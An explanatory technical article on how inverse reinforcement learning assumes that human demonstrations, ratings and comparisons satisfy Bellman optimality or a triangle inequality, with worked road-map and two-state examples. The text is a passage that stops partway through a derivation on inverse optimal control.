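# Triangle-inequality and Bellman-optimality constraints on human feedback in inverse reinforcement learning

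## What the two constraints say and which human data they apply to

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's behaviour or feedback. A reward function gives a number to each step a person or machine can take, with higher numbers for better steps. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies the case where the observed behaviour is optimal. Control engineers work with costs instead of rewards and call the task inverse optimal control, which *Triangle Inequality for Inverse Optimal Control* (Mitsuhashi and Ishii, 2023) describes as estimating the cost function of an expert who behaves optimally. Reward learning is a broader term that covers learning from ratings and comparisons as well as behaviour.

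Human data alone rarely determine the reward function, so algorithms rely on assumptions about how the data relate to it. Many of these assumptions amount to a triangle inequality or to Bellman optimality. In its everyday form, the triangle inequality means that the distance from A to C is no greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Bellman optimality means that the value of a situation equals the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of the situation that follows. Both are theorems about a perfect decision-maker, but whether people's actions and reports satisfy them is an empirical question.

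### Rewards, policies and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker is in some state, picks an action, moves to a next state and receives a reward. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, for each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the standard definitions of three further quantities. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward that one can expect from state *s* under policy π. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is *a* and the policy takes over afterwards. The difference between them, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is the advantage: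 how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. A star marks the best policy, and its value function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^{\star}(s) = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\star}(s')\right]$$

The expectation averages over the next states *s′* when the outcome of an action is uncertain.

For example, on a map with three places, the road from A to B costs 2, the road from B to C costs 3, and a direct road from A to C costs 6. A traveller wants to reach C, rewards are costs with a minus sign, and there is no discounting. The value is 0 at C and −3 at B. At A the traveller can go through B for −2 − 3 = −5 or take the direct road for −6, so the best value is −5, and the cost-to-go (the value with its sign reversed) is 5. A traveller who chooses between the two roads at A by tossing a coin has a value of −5.5 there. For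 that traveller, the road to B has an advantage of +0.5 and the direct road has an advantage of −0.5. The advantage depends on the policy, so if the traveller always goes through B, the advantage of doing so falls to 0.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer knows the roads but not their costs, and sees the traveller go from A through B to C. If the traveller is optimal, the observer learns only that the two short roads together cost no more than the direct one. Costs of 2, 3 and 6 are consistent with this, but so are 1, 1 and 100, or three zeros.

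In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate three causes of this ambiguity. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. Second, rescaling a reward changes only its units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Third, behaviour in one environment may not distinguish between two rewards that would lead to different choices in another. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter can remove this third cause by choosing further environments for the same person, at least when the person acts optimally in all of them. More data from a single environment will not remove it. Skalse and colleagues define the ambiguity in the limit of infinite data. One transformation they include can be shown on the map, where lowering the cost of the road into B by 1 and raising the cost of the road out of B by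 1 leaves the cost of every route from A to C unchanged.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Any reward that singles out the route through B is enough to direct the same traveller along the same roads, but predicting behaviour in new circumstances is harder. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of a driver seen speeding, who may enjoy speed or may be late. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but they lead to opposite predictions for a day when the driver has plenty of time.

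Researchers have commonly responded by adding assumptions until one reward remains. Some of these are tie-breaking rules that involve no claim about the person, such as Ng and Russell's preference for rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. Others are claims about how the person's data relate to the reward. Without an assumption of this second kind, a recorded journey gives no information about what the traveller wanted. Lazzati and Metelli therefore define feedback as data together with such an assumption. The same demonstrations can be interpreted differently depending on whether we assume the person always acts optimally or acts with some randomness.

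### Three reports about one map

Besides using people's journeys as data, an observer could ask them for the least cost of each trip. Their answers show how the two constraints differ.

A person who reports costs of 2 from A to B, 3 from B to C and 6 from A to C breaks the triangle inequality, because 6 is more than 2 + 3. Reports of 2, 3 and 4 satisfy the inequality but break Bellman optimality, because the cheapest route from A to C costs 5. Only 2, 3 and 5 passes both tests. The inequality sets an upper limit on the reported cost from A to C, while the Bellman equation determines its exact value. Anyone can check the inequality from the three reports alone, but checking Bellman optimality requires knowing the roads and their costs.

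Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, use a physical analogy to explain what closes the gap between the two constraints. If two objects are tied together with several chains and pulled apart, they stop at the length of the shortest chain. On the map, the roads cap the three distances at 2, 3 and 6, the triangle inequality lowers the cap of 6 to 5, and pulling A and C as far apart as the caps allow gives exactly 5. The report of 4 corresponds to a slack chain. Wang and colleagues prove that this method recovers the optimal costs in environments where actions have deterministic outcomes and the data cover the relevant states and goals, but their proof does not address human judgement.

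A distance is a metric if it is never negative, is zero only between a thing and itself, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Travel costs usually differ by direction, since cycling up a hill is harder than rolling down it. A quasimetric allows this difference but still obeys the triangle inequality. *A space of goals* (2021) finds that the optimal value function with its sign reversed is a quasimetric and in general not a metric. The choice between them affects which reports are possible. If the costs on the map were the same both ways, the trip from A to C would have to cost at least 1, because otherwise going from B back to A for 2 and then on to C would cost less than the 3 reported for B to C. A quasimetric sets no such minimum on the three one-way reports.

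Even in the ideal case, the triangle inequality constrains values only when there are several goals. As Wang and colleagues point out, the optimal value function for a single fixed goal can be any function at all. The inequality also holds for the best policy but not for policies in general. For a traveller who takes the direct road out of habit, 2, 3 and 6 are the correct figures, even though they violate the inequality. *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (2024) establishes conditions under which the values of other policies obey it too.

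The inequality still holds under discounting, but it is looser. If every step costs 1 and γ is 0.9, then trips of two, three and five steps have discounted costs of about 1.90, 2.71 and 4.10. The five-step trip costs less than the 4.61 total for the two shorter trips, even though the best route passes through B.

### Choices, and a second meaning of "triangle inequality"

Much human feedback comes as a choice between two options, and people do not always choose the same way twice. The choice probability is the probability that a person picks one option over the other. The most common link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, in which this probability is a logistic function of the difference between two scores. For two pieces of behaviour with total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$:

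$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(G_1 - G_2))}$$

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The route through B has a total of −5 and the direct road has −6, so a person prefers the route through B about 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 88% with β = 2. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this kind of model for many sorts of human data and shows that, as β grows without limit, the model reduces to the constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as the rejected one.

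Researchers on choice also use the term "triangle inequality" for two conditions on the probability of choosing one option over another, which judgements of distance cannot test. The stochastic triangle inequality uses the preference gap, defined as a choice probability minus one half. It requires the gap between the best and worst of three options to be no larger than the sum of the gaps between best and middle and between middle and worst. The random-ranking triangle inequality requires P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) to be at most 1, which holds if each choice comes from a randomly drawn transitive ranking. Choice probabilities of 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C satisfy the random-ranking condition but break the stochastic one.

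### The forms of human data

| Human data | What the person supplies | Constraint that algorithms place on it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A route, or the action taken in each state | Bellman optimality: no other action has a higher optimal Q-value in that state. One method in inverse optimal control adds a triangle inequality on the value function. |
| Distance or similarity judgements | A number for each pair of things | The numbers form a metric or a quasimetric. |
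| Ratings of actions | Praise, criticism or a score | The rating equals the action's advantage under the current policy, or its optimal Q-value. |
| Comparisons of behaviour | A choice between two pieces of behaviour | The choice probability follows from the difference in total reward, or in regret (the value lost compared with acting optimally). Some methods assume a stochastic triangle inequality instead. |

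Jeon and colleagues' own catalogue of feedback types is longer and includes physical corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. It leaves out judgements of distance or similarity. This makes sense because their approach treats each piece of feedback as a choice that approximately maximises reward, and someone who calls two towns close has not chosen anything.

The row on ratings covers two conflicting interpretations, and an algorithm has to adopt one before it can use a trainer's thumbs-up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts TAMER, which interprets a person's feedback as the optimal Q-value of an action, with COACH, which interprets it as the advantage. For the coin-tossing traveller who takes the road to B, TAMER's interpretation predicts a rating of −5 and COACH's predicts +0.5.

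Good results with several kinds of feedback also don't show that people's feedback fits the table. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, and some of the models matched an expert's performance in three. But a program generated all the feedback from a known reward function. The ratings were binned returns and the demonstrations came from trained expert policies, so apart from added noise, the feedback fit the table by design.

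### True of the optimum, assumed of the person

The optimal value function satisfies the triangle inequality because the plans from A to C include those that pass through B, so the best plan from A to C is at least as good as the best one through B. This is true regardless of human psychology, so applying the inequality to a person's reports requires the further assumption that the person knows the optimal costs and reports them, at least approximately.

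The report of 2, 3 and 6 shows how much depends on this addition. The person may have overlooked the route through B, or may have reported the cost of the route they usually take. They may also have understood the question as one about roads, in which case 6 is correct. Another possibility is that the map leaves something out. The proof requires the state to contain everything that affects what comes next, and a traveller who arrives at B tired may find the second leg harder than someone who starts there fresh. If tiredness adds 1 to the cost of that leg, the trip through B costs this traveller 6, and all three reports are accurate.

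An algorithm with the inequality built in cannot tell these cases apart. It cannot represent 2, 3 and 6, so it replaces them with the closest fit by least squares, which is about 2.33, 3.33 and 5.67. These numbers satisfy the inequality, but the two that were right under every reading are now wrong, and the third matches neither the direct road nor the cheapest route. The algorithm leaves the report of 2, 3 and 4 unchanged. Whether the constraint is useful depends on why people's reports violate it. If the reports were noisy versions of 2, 3 and 5, the constraint could help by pulling many errors back towards the truth.

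Demonstrations raise the same problem. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, someone can drive one way and want a self-driving car to drive another. Bellman optimality might then describe the demonstration well and still lead to the wrong reward. One remedy is to loosen the constraint. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lets the demonstrator fall short of optimal by up to a set amount. A larger amount admits more reward functions, which lowers the risk of excluding the true reward but restores some of the ambiguity that the assumption was meant to remove.

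All of this assumes that a true reward exists. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes in a footnote that there may be none when people judge by taste and their preferences are inconsistent. In that case, the person's reports would not reflect any optimal value function, and a constraint that made them consistent would create a preference instead of recovering one.

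## Demonstrations assumed to be Bellman-optimal: reward inference by linear programming

If a person acts optimally, each action they don't take gives an inequality that the unknown reward must satisfy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards that satisfy these inequalities, then chooses among them by linear programming, a method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

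### From the Bellman equation to linear constraints

Suppose an environment has *n* states and the reward depends only on the state, so the reward function is a list *R* of *n* numbers. Each choice of actions has a matrix *P* of transition probabilities, whose row *P*(*i*) gives the probability of moving from state *i* to each state. Let $P_{\text{best}}$ be the matrix for the demonstrator's actions and $P_{\text{alt}}$ the matrix for some alternative.

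The value of each state under the demonstrator's policy is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which gives an equation that we can solve for *V*:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{\text{best}} V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = (I - \gamma P_{\text{best}})^{-1} R$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse exists when γ is below 1, and its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the expected discounted number of visits to state *j* by a demonstrator starting in state *i*.

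Bellman optimality requires the demonstrator's action in state *i* to do at least as well as the alternative:

$$R(i) + \gamma P_{\text{best}}(i) V \;\ge\; R(i) + \gamma P_{\text{alt}}(i) V$$

The reward of the current state cancels, and so does γ if it is above zero. Substituting the expression for *V* leaves the constraint that Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call fundamental to the problem:

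$$\big(P_{\text{best}}(i) - P_{\text{alt}}(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{\text{best}})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

Everything to the left of *R* depends only on the environment and the demonstrator's policy, so the constraint is linear in the reward. With *k* actions there are *n*(*k* − 1) of these constraints. Although each one covers only deviating from the policy for one step and then returning to it, the policy is optimal for *R* if and only if all of them hold.

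### An example with two states

Consider an environment with two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always work. The demonstrator switches from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. The value of state 2 is $R_2/(1-\gamma)$, and the value of state 1 is $R_1 + \gamma R_2/(1-\gamma)$. In both states the demonstrator's action leads to state 2 and the alternative leads to state 1, so both constraints require state 2 to have at least as high a value as state 1. Subtracting one value from the other leaves $R_2 - R_1$, and the two constraints reduce to one condition:

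$$R_2 \ge R_1$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0 and 1, for example, the values are 9 and 10, and staying in state 1 for one extra step lowers the demonstrator's return by 0.9. Rewards of 0 and 0.001, or of −3 and 100, fit the same behaviour, so we can infer from the demonstration which state the person prefers, but not how strongly.

Two equal rewards also satisfy the constraint. The zero reward satisfies it in every environment because the product is always zero, which the constraint allows. Like every constant reward, it is useless because it fits the opposite of the demonstrator's behavior equally well.

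### Picking one reward from many

To avoid the zero reward, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* includes a preference for a wide margin in the linear programme. In the version that Komanduru and Honorio restate, the programme sums the gaps between the demonstrator's action and the next best action over all states, subtracts a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, and maximises the result while keeping every reward between −$R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states.

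In the two-state example, the programme maximises $2(R_2 - R_1) - \lambda(|R_1| + |R_2|)$. If $R_{\max}$ is 1 and λ is below 2, it returns −1 for state 1 and +1 for state 2. If λ is above 2, it returns zero for both. The demonstrator's behaviour is the same in both cases, so whether the programme infers a preference depends on the analyst's choice of λ, and the strength of any inferred preference depends on the choice of $R_{\max}$.

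Komanduru and Honorio instead replace the 0 on the right-hand side of every constraint with 1, which excludes the zero reward. Among the rewards that satisfy the new constraints, they choose those with the smallest total size. In the example, the difference between the two rewards must be at least 1. The solution is still not unique, since rewards of 0 and 1, −1 and 0, or −0.5 and 0.5 all have the same total size. But these differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same behaviour.

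The advantage of this rule is a guarantee for environments whose transition probabilities the analyst has to estimate from data. The guarantee depends on a margin, which is the largest amount by which any reward whose absolute values add up to 1 can satisfy all the constraints. If the estimated constraint coefficients are wrong by no more than half this margin, the reward that the method finds makes the demonstrator's policy optimal in the true environment. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and actions, but also with the inverse square of the margin. The guarantee covers errors in estimating the environment but not errors by the demonstrator.

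### What one lapse does

Suppose the demonstrator stays in state 1 on one occasion before switching, perhaps through inattention. If the algorithm treats this action as optimal too, staying must be at least as good as switching, which requires $R_1 \ge R_2$. Together with the earlier constraint this gives

$$R_1 = R_2$$

Only constant rewards remain, and they carry no information about what the demonstrator wanted. The margin falls from 1 to 0, and Komanduru and Honorio's sample requirement becomes infinite.

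The constraints also don't depend on how often each action occurs. One lapse in a thousand visits to state 1 has the same effect as five hundred. In a larger environment, a single lapse does less damage because it makes two actions equally good in only one state, but lapses in other states add more equalities. An analyst can avoid this by deleting the rarer action as a mistake, but that replaces the assumption that people act optimally with a theory about when they don't.

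### Keeping the whole set of rewards

A feasible reward set contains every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Kim, Zhang and colleagues estimate such a set from recorded trajectories alone in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024). They represent behaviour by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time the demonstrator spends taking each action in each state. The expected reward is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by its share of time, so it is linear in the rewards.

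To test whether the demonstrator could have done better, they introduce a second unknown list *v*, with one number per state, and require it to satisfy

$$v(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for every state and action}$$

Any *v* that satisfies these inequalities is an upper bound on the return any policy can achieve from each state. If some such *v* gives a starting value equal to the demonstrator's return, no other policy does better. Kim and colleagues allow these two quantities to differ by a chosen amount, with a further allowance for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. All the conditions are jointly linear in *r* and *v*, so a linear programme can efficiently search for pairs that satisfy them.

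The allowance repairs the two-state example. Suppose that the demonstrator starts in state 1, stays there for one step by mistake and then switches for good. With γ = 0.9, the mistake costs 0.9 times $R_2 - R_1$ if state 2 is better. If state 1 is better, leaving it for good costs 8.1 times $R_1 - R_2$. An allowed loss of zero leaves only $R_1 = R_2$, as before. An allowed loss of 0.9 leaves every reward for which

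$$-0.11 \;\le\; R_2 - R_1 \;\le\; 1$$

The set again contains the true rewards of 0 and 1, and most rewards in it favour state 2 because the demonstrator spent nearly all the time there. It also contains constant rewards and a few that slightly favour state 1, so an algorithm still needs a way to pick one reward from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that gives the demonstrator the largest advantage over someone who acts at random.

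Their framework handles comparisons the same way. If a person prefers one journey to another, the total reward of the rejected journey may exceed that of the chosen one by no more than a set allowance. This requires no Bradley-Terry model or other formula for choice probabilities. Without the allowance, two contradictory answers about the same pair would force the two journeys to have equal total reward, which is a new form of the problem caused by the lapse.

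For demonstrations, the guarantee is that, with high probability, every reward in the estimated set makes the demonstrator nearly optimal compared with behaviour that stays close enough to the recorded data. The main error term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded journeys. Another term depends on the length of the journeys, and recording more journeys of the same length does not reduce it. In the paper's experiments, which use a discount rate of 0.95 and 20-step journeys, this term is at least 0.72, on a scale where two policies can differ by at most 2. For comparisons, 1,000 answers guarantee with 95% confidence that a new answer has less than about a 4% chance of breaking the allowance. But the zero reward also meets this guarantee, since it never ranks a rejected journey above a chosen one.

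Kim and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data in randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions, one of which always earned 1.0 and the other 0.9. The linear programmes generally came closer to the optimal behaviour than methods that fit a probability model, and adding comparisons to demonstrations improved the results further. However, the test on comparisons favoured the linear programme. The simulated judge always chose the journey with the higher total, so its answers never contradicted each other, while the rival method was designed for a judge that makes random errors, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A test with noisy answers would show more about how well the linear programme works with human feedback.

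### Several imperfect demonstrators

The allowance can also differ between demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a declared maximum loss for each of several demonstrators to define a set of feasible rewards for each one. It keeps only the rewards that lie in every set.

In the two-state example, suppose that a second demonstrator switches to state 2 at once and has a declared loss of zero. This demonstrator's set requires $R_2 \ge R_1$. Combining it with the set from the demonstrator who lapsed removes the rewards that favour state 1 and leaves those for which $R_2 - R_1$ is between 0 and 1. The true rewards remain because the declared loss of 0.9 was correct. If the analyst had declared 0.45, the largest possible difference would have been 0.5, and the method would have excluded the true rewards. The theory assumes that the analyst never makes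 this mistake.

Under that assumption, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. The paper also gives a condition that guarantees the set shrinks, based on how much time the new demonstrator spends on actions that nobody has shown before. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 state-action pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time outside them, a declared loss below 0.2/50 = 0.004 guarantees that it shrinks. This threshold is small partly because the method scales all rewards to add up to 1.

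Two further results concern how close the remaining rewards are to the right ones. The first says that if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and their declared losses are small, then the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. The second requires the demonstrators to cover enough different skills that every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by some demonstrator's behaviour. It also requires the declared losses to be nearly exact in the relevant cases, but no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal.

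A grid-world experiment tests both situations. The grid has 400 cells and 20 shortcut portals, and each simulated demonstrator knows how to use only some of the portals. The researchers recorded 100 journeys per demonstrator and averaged the results over 20 random maps. They measured how much the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward, so lower is better. They compared the results with those of maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often.

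| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more interesting because no demonstrator in them performs well alone. Maximum-entropy IRL gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, but 19 of the 20 walk past any given portal. The feasible-set method can combine their separate skills because it allows each demonstrator to be suboptimal.

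The same approach worked in a small test with a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and made incorrect calls to the others. With the feasible-set method, the trained model scored a perfect answer above an almost perfect one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

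All of these demonstrators were programs with deliberate gaps in their knowledge. In the grid world, the researchers gave every demonstrator the same allowance of 0.1, so the method did not need precise estimates of each one's skill. When the demonstrators are people, an analyst who does not know the true reward will rarely know how much of it they are losing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests treating the limits as settings to tune, starting with generous values and gradually tightening them.

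### Behaviour alone cannot refute the assumption

Every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, so recorded behaviour cannot disprove Bellman optimality unless the researcher knows something about the reward. A driver who takes a longer road than necessary may be minimising driving time, tolls or left turns instead of distance. Comparing people's routes with shortest paths therefore tests both whether people act optimally and whether they want to minimise distance.

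Changes of mind can provide a test that depends less on this guess. Suppose someone prefers £15 in six days to £10 in five days, but five days later takes £10 immediately over £15 the next day. With a constant discount rate, moving both payments closer by the same number of days cannot reverse their order, whatever the rate is. A reversal is evidence against a constant rate unless something else in the person's situation has changed. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future steeply and the distant future only slightly, predicts this pattern. If a person divides each payment by one plus the delay in days, £15 beats £10 by 2.14 to 1.67 in advance, but five days later £10 beats £15 by 10 to 7.5.

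Other departures from optimality are harder to isolate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that researchers cannot assign a chosen bias to a volunteer, and that real people show several biases at once. Researchers also cannot independently observe the reward a person is pursuing, so they cannot easily check whether an algorithm inferred it correctly. Chan and colleagues therefore simulate biased people whose true rewards they know.

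### Biases as altered Bellman equations

Chan and colleagues model each bias by altering one part of the Bellman equation. Each alteration has a parameter that controls its strength.

| Part of the equation | Bias | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random error | The person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*) |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power *n* and rescale, so that a large *n* makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
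| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × the value of the outcome) and rescale |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Replace a gain of *r* with log(1 + *r*), and a loss of *r* with −*c* log(1 + *r*) |
| Sum of present and future | Attention to peaks | Replace the sum with the larger of *r* and (1 − α)*r* + α*V* |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or plan only *h* steps ahead |
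| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Replace *r* + γ*V* with (*r* + *V*)/(1 + *kV*) |

The altered equations are useful because an algorithm can solve them with the same methods as the original, but they do not always capture the whole bias. In the last row, delaying two positive payments by one more step turns each value *V* into *V*/(1 + *kV*), which never changes their order. So although the equation makes future rewards lose value unevenly, it does not produce the change of mind in the £10 and £15 example.

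A person's bias can mislead an algorithm that assumes optimality. At a crossroads, one road leads to a reward of 1 after one step, and the other leads to a reward of 3 after four steps. With γ = 0.99, the distant reward is better, but a person who plans only three steps ahead never considers it and takes the nearer one. The algorithm infers that the distant reward is worth at most 1.03, about a third of its true value. More data won't help, because the person makes the same choice every time.

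Chan and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated people with each bias and had an algorithm infer the reward as if these people were merely noisy, with β = 10. The results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. They also found large harm in a driving simulation. In many cases, using the right type of bias without knowing its exact strength worked much better than the noisy model.

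Their other main result is that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one, but only to an algorithm that has the right model of the bias. When the algorithm had that model, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the simulated person revealed more than an optimal person did. The driving simulation shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four possible rewards, so the behaviour provided almost no information (0.004 nats, where 1.39 would identify the reward). A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and provided 0.696 nats.

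### Treating departures as noise

Under strict optimality, the lapse in the two-state example destroyed all the information, but if choice is noisy, we can use it to estimate how strong the preference is relative to the noise. Suppose the demonstrator stays in state 1 on one visit in 20, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β*Q*), with Q-values computed for the best policy. With γ = 0.9, this lapse rate implies that β times $R_2 - R_1$ is about 3.3. We cannot determine β and $R_2 - R_1$ separately from this behaviour alone, since a difference of 3.3 with β = 1 predicts the same lapses as a difference of 0.33 with β = 10.

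The same model predicts that the demonstrator will also leave state 2 by mistake on one visit in 20. A demonstrator who often hesitates in state 1 but never leaves state 2 has some other reason for hesitating, so it would be wrong to treat the hesitation as noise.

Most algorithms do not estimate β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note that earlier work often sets it to 1 or another fixed value for all kinds of feedback. They ask a person to pursue a known reward, estimate β from the result, and use that estimate to infer an unknown reward. In simulations, the estimated β worked better than a fixed β of 1 for people who were short-sighted or attended to peaks, but made no difference for optimistic people. It often did much worse than an algorithm that knew the true bias.

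The value of β explains much of the apparent conflict between this and the finding that the noisy model can be worse than no inference at all. At the crossroads, the model gives the short-sighted choice a probability of 13% under the true rewards with β = 1, but only about one in 160 million with β = 10. With a high β, observing this choice therefore leads the algorithm to assign almost no probability to the true rewards. Estimating β from the same person's choices at similar crossroads with known rewards would have given a value close to zero. The algorithm would then learn almost nothing from the short-sighted choice, but it would not draw a false conclusion from it either. Ghosal and colleagues accordingly advise erring toward a low β when a good estimate is unavailable. Strict Bellman optimality is the limit in which β becomes infinite, so by this reasoning it is the riskiest setting.

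Neither study shows how accurate a model of a person has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference. In any environment with continuous actions, and for any set of demonstrations, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data.

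Hong and colleagues also prove that, under a further condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The condition roughly means that raising a reward cannot make an action first less attractive and then more attractive again. They found a simple navigation problem that violates it, but many of the biases they simulated did not. If the model assumes strict optimality, however, a single lapse by the demonstrator makes the bound uninformative, because they measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when a person does something to which the model gives zero probability.

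### People pursuing a reward that the researchers know

Any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, a problem researchers can avoid by assigning rewards to real people. Ghosal and colleagues assigned five known reward functions to seven participants aged 21 to 58, who moved through a grid world. Each participant gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons per reward function, for a total of 175 demonstrations and 175 comparisons. For each reward function, the researchers estimated β from the participant's data on the other four and then tried to recover that reward function.

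The participants answered the comparisons almost optimally, so estimating β made little difference. Their demonstrations were less reliable, and estimating β led to better inferences than fixing it at 1, especially when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for next. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using controls that slipped, so the contrast partly reflects the design. It shows that the same person can be close to optimal when judging journeys and far from it when steering through them, but results from seven people using slippery controls provide little evidence of how often drivers or pedestrians depart from their own best plans.

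Hong and colleagues instead derived a bias from real human demonstrations. They report that, as in their simulations, small errors in the model of these people did not lead to large errors in the reward. This is encouraging for methods that start from a roughly correct model of how people act. That requirement is weaker than Bellman optimality, but an analyst still has to check that it holds for the task.

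## A triangle inequality added to the Bellman equation in inverse optimal control

The constraints in the previous section compare a demonstrator's actions with the alternatives one step at a time. Control engineers usually describe movement in continuous time, where the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation. Mitsuhashi and Ishii argue that the HJB equation alone is not enough to recover an expert's costs, so they add a triangle inequality to it.

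### The Bellman equation in continuous time

Let *x* be the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a robot arm, and let *u* be the control. The state changes at the rate *f*(*x*, *u*), costs accumulate at the rate ℓ(*x*, *u*), and *V*(*x*) is the cost-to-go. Over a short time *h*, Bellman optimality requires

$$V(x) = \min_u \big[\ell(x,u)\,h + V(x + f(x,u)\,h)\big]$$

If *V* is smooth, the last term is close to $V(x) + h\,\nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x,u)$, where ∇*V* is the slope of *V* in each direction. Subtracting *V*(*x*) from both sides and dividing by *h* gives the HJB equation:

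$$0 = \min_u \big[\ell(x,u) + \nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x,u)\big]$$

The cost-to-go falls exactly as fast as costs accumulate under the best control, and more slowly than that under a worse one. If the task has a deadline, *V* also depends on the time *t*, and −∂*V*/∂*t* replaces the zero on the left side of the equation.

For example, a driver sets the velocity *u* of a cart on a straight track. The cart is *x* metres from its goal, and a negative velocity brings it closer. Each second adds 1 to the total cost for time and *u*² for effort. The best plan is to travel toward the goal at one metre per second, which adds 2 per second and therefore 2 per metre, so *V*(*x*) = 2*x*. The bracket in the HJB equation is then 1 + *u*² + 2*u* = (1 + *u*)², which has a minimum of zero at *u* = −1.

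The best control in this example is −*V*′/2, where *V*′ is the slope of the cost-to-go. Lee, Choi and Oh use a general version of this formula, which applies when the control enters the dynamics linearly and effort costs grow with its square. If we know the effort cost, we can work out the slope of *V* from an observed control, in the directions that the control can affect.

### Why the equation does not determine the costs

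In inverse optimal control, both ℓ and *V* are unknown. *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (2018) writes each as a weighted sum of known features and substitutes the observed states and controls into the HJB equation. The result's difference from zero is the "inverse Bellman error", and the weights should make it small.

A small error does not guarantee the right costs. Suppose the cart slows down as it approaches the goal, so that *u* = −*x*. The observer assumes a cost rate of *qx*² + *u*² and a cost-to-go of *px*². Substituting the observed control gives

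$$q + 1 - 2p = 0$$

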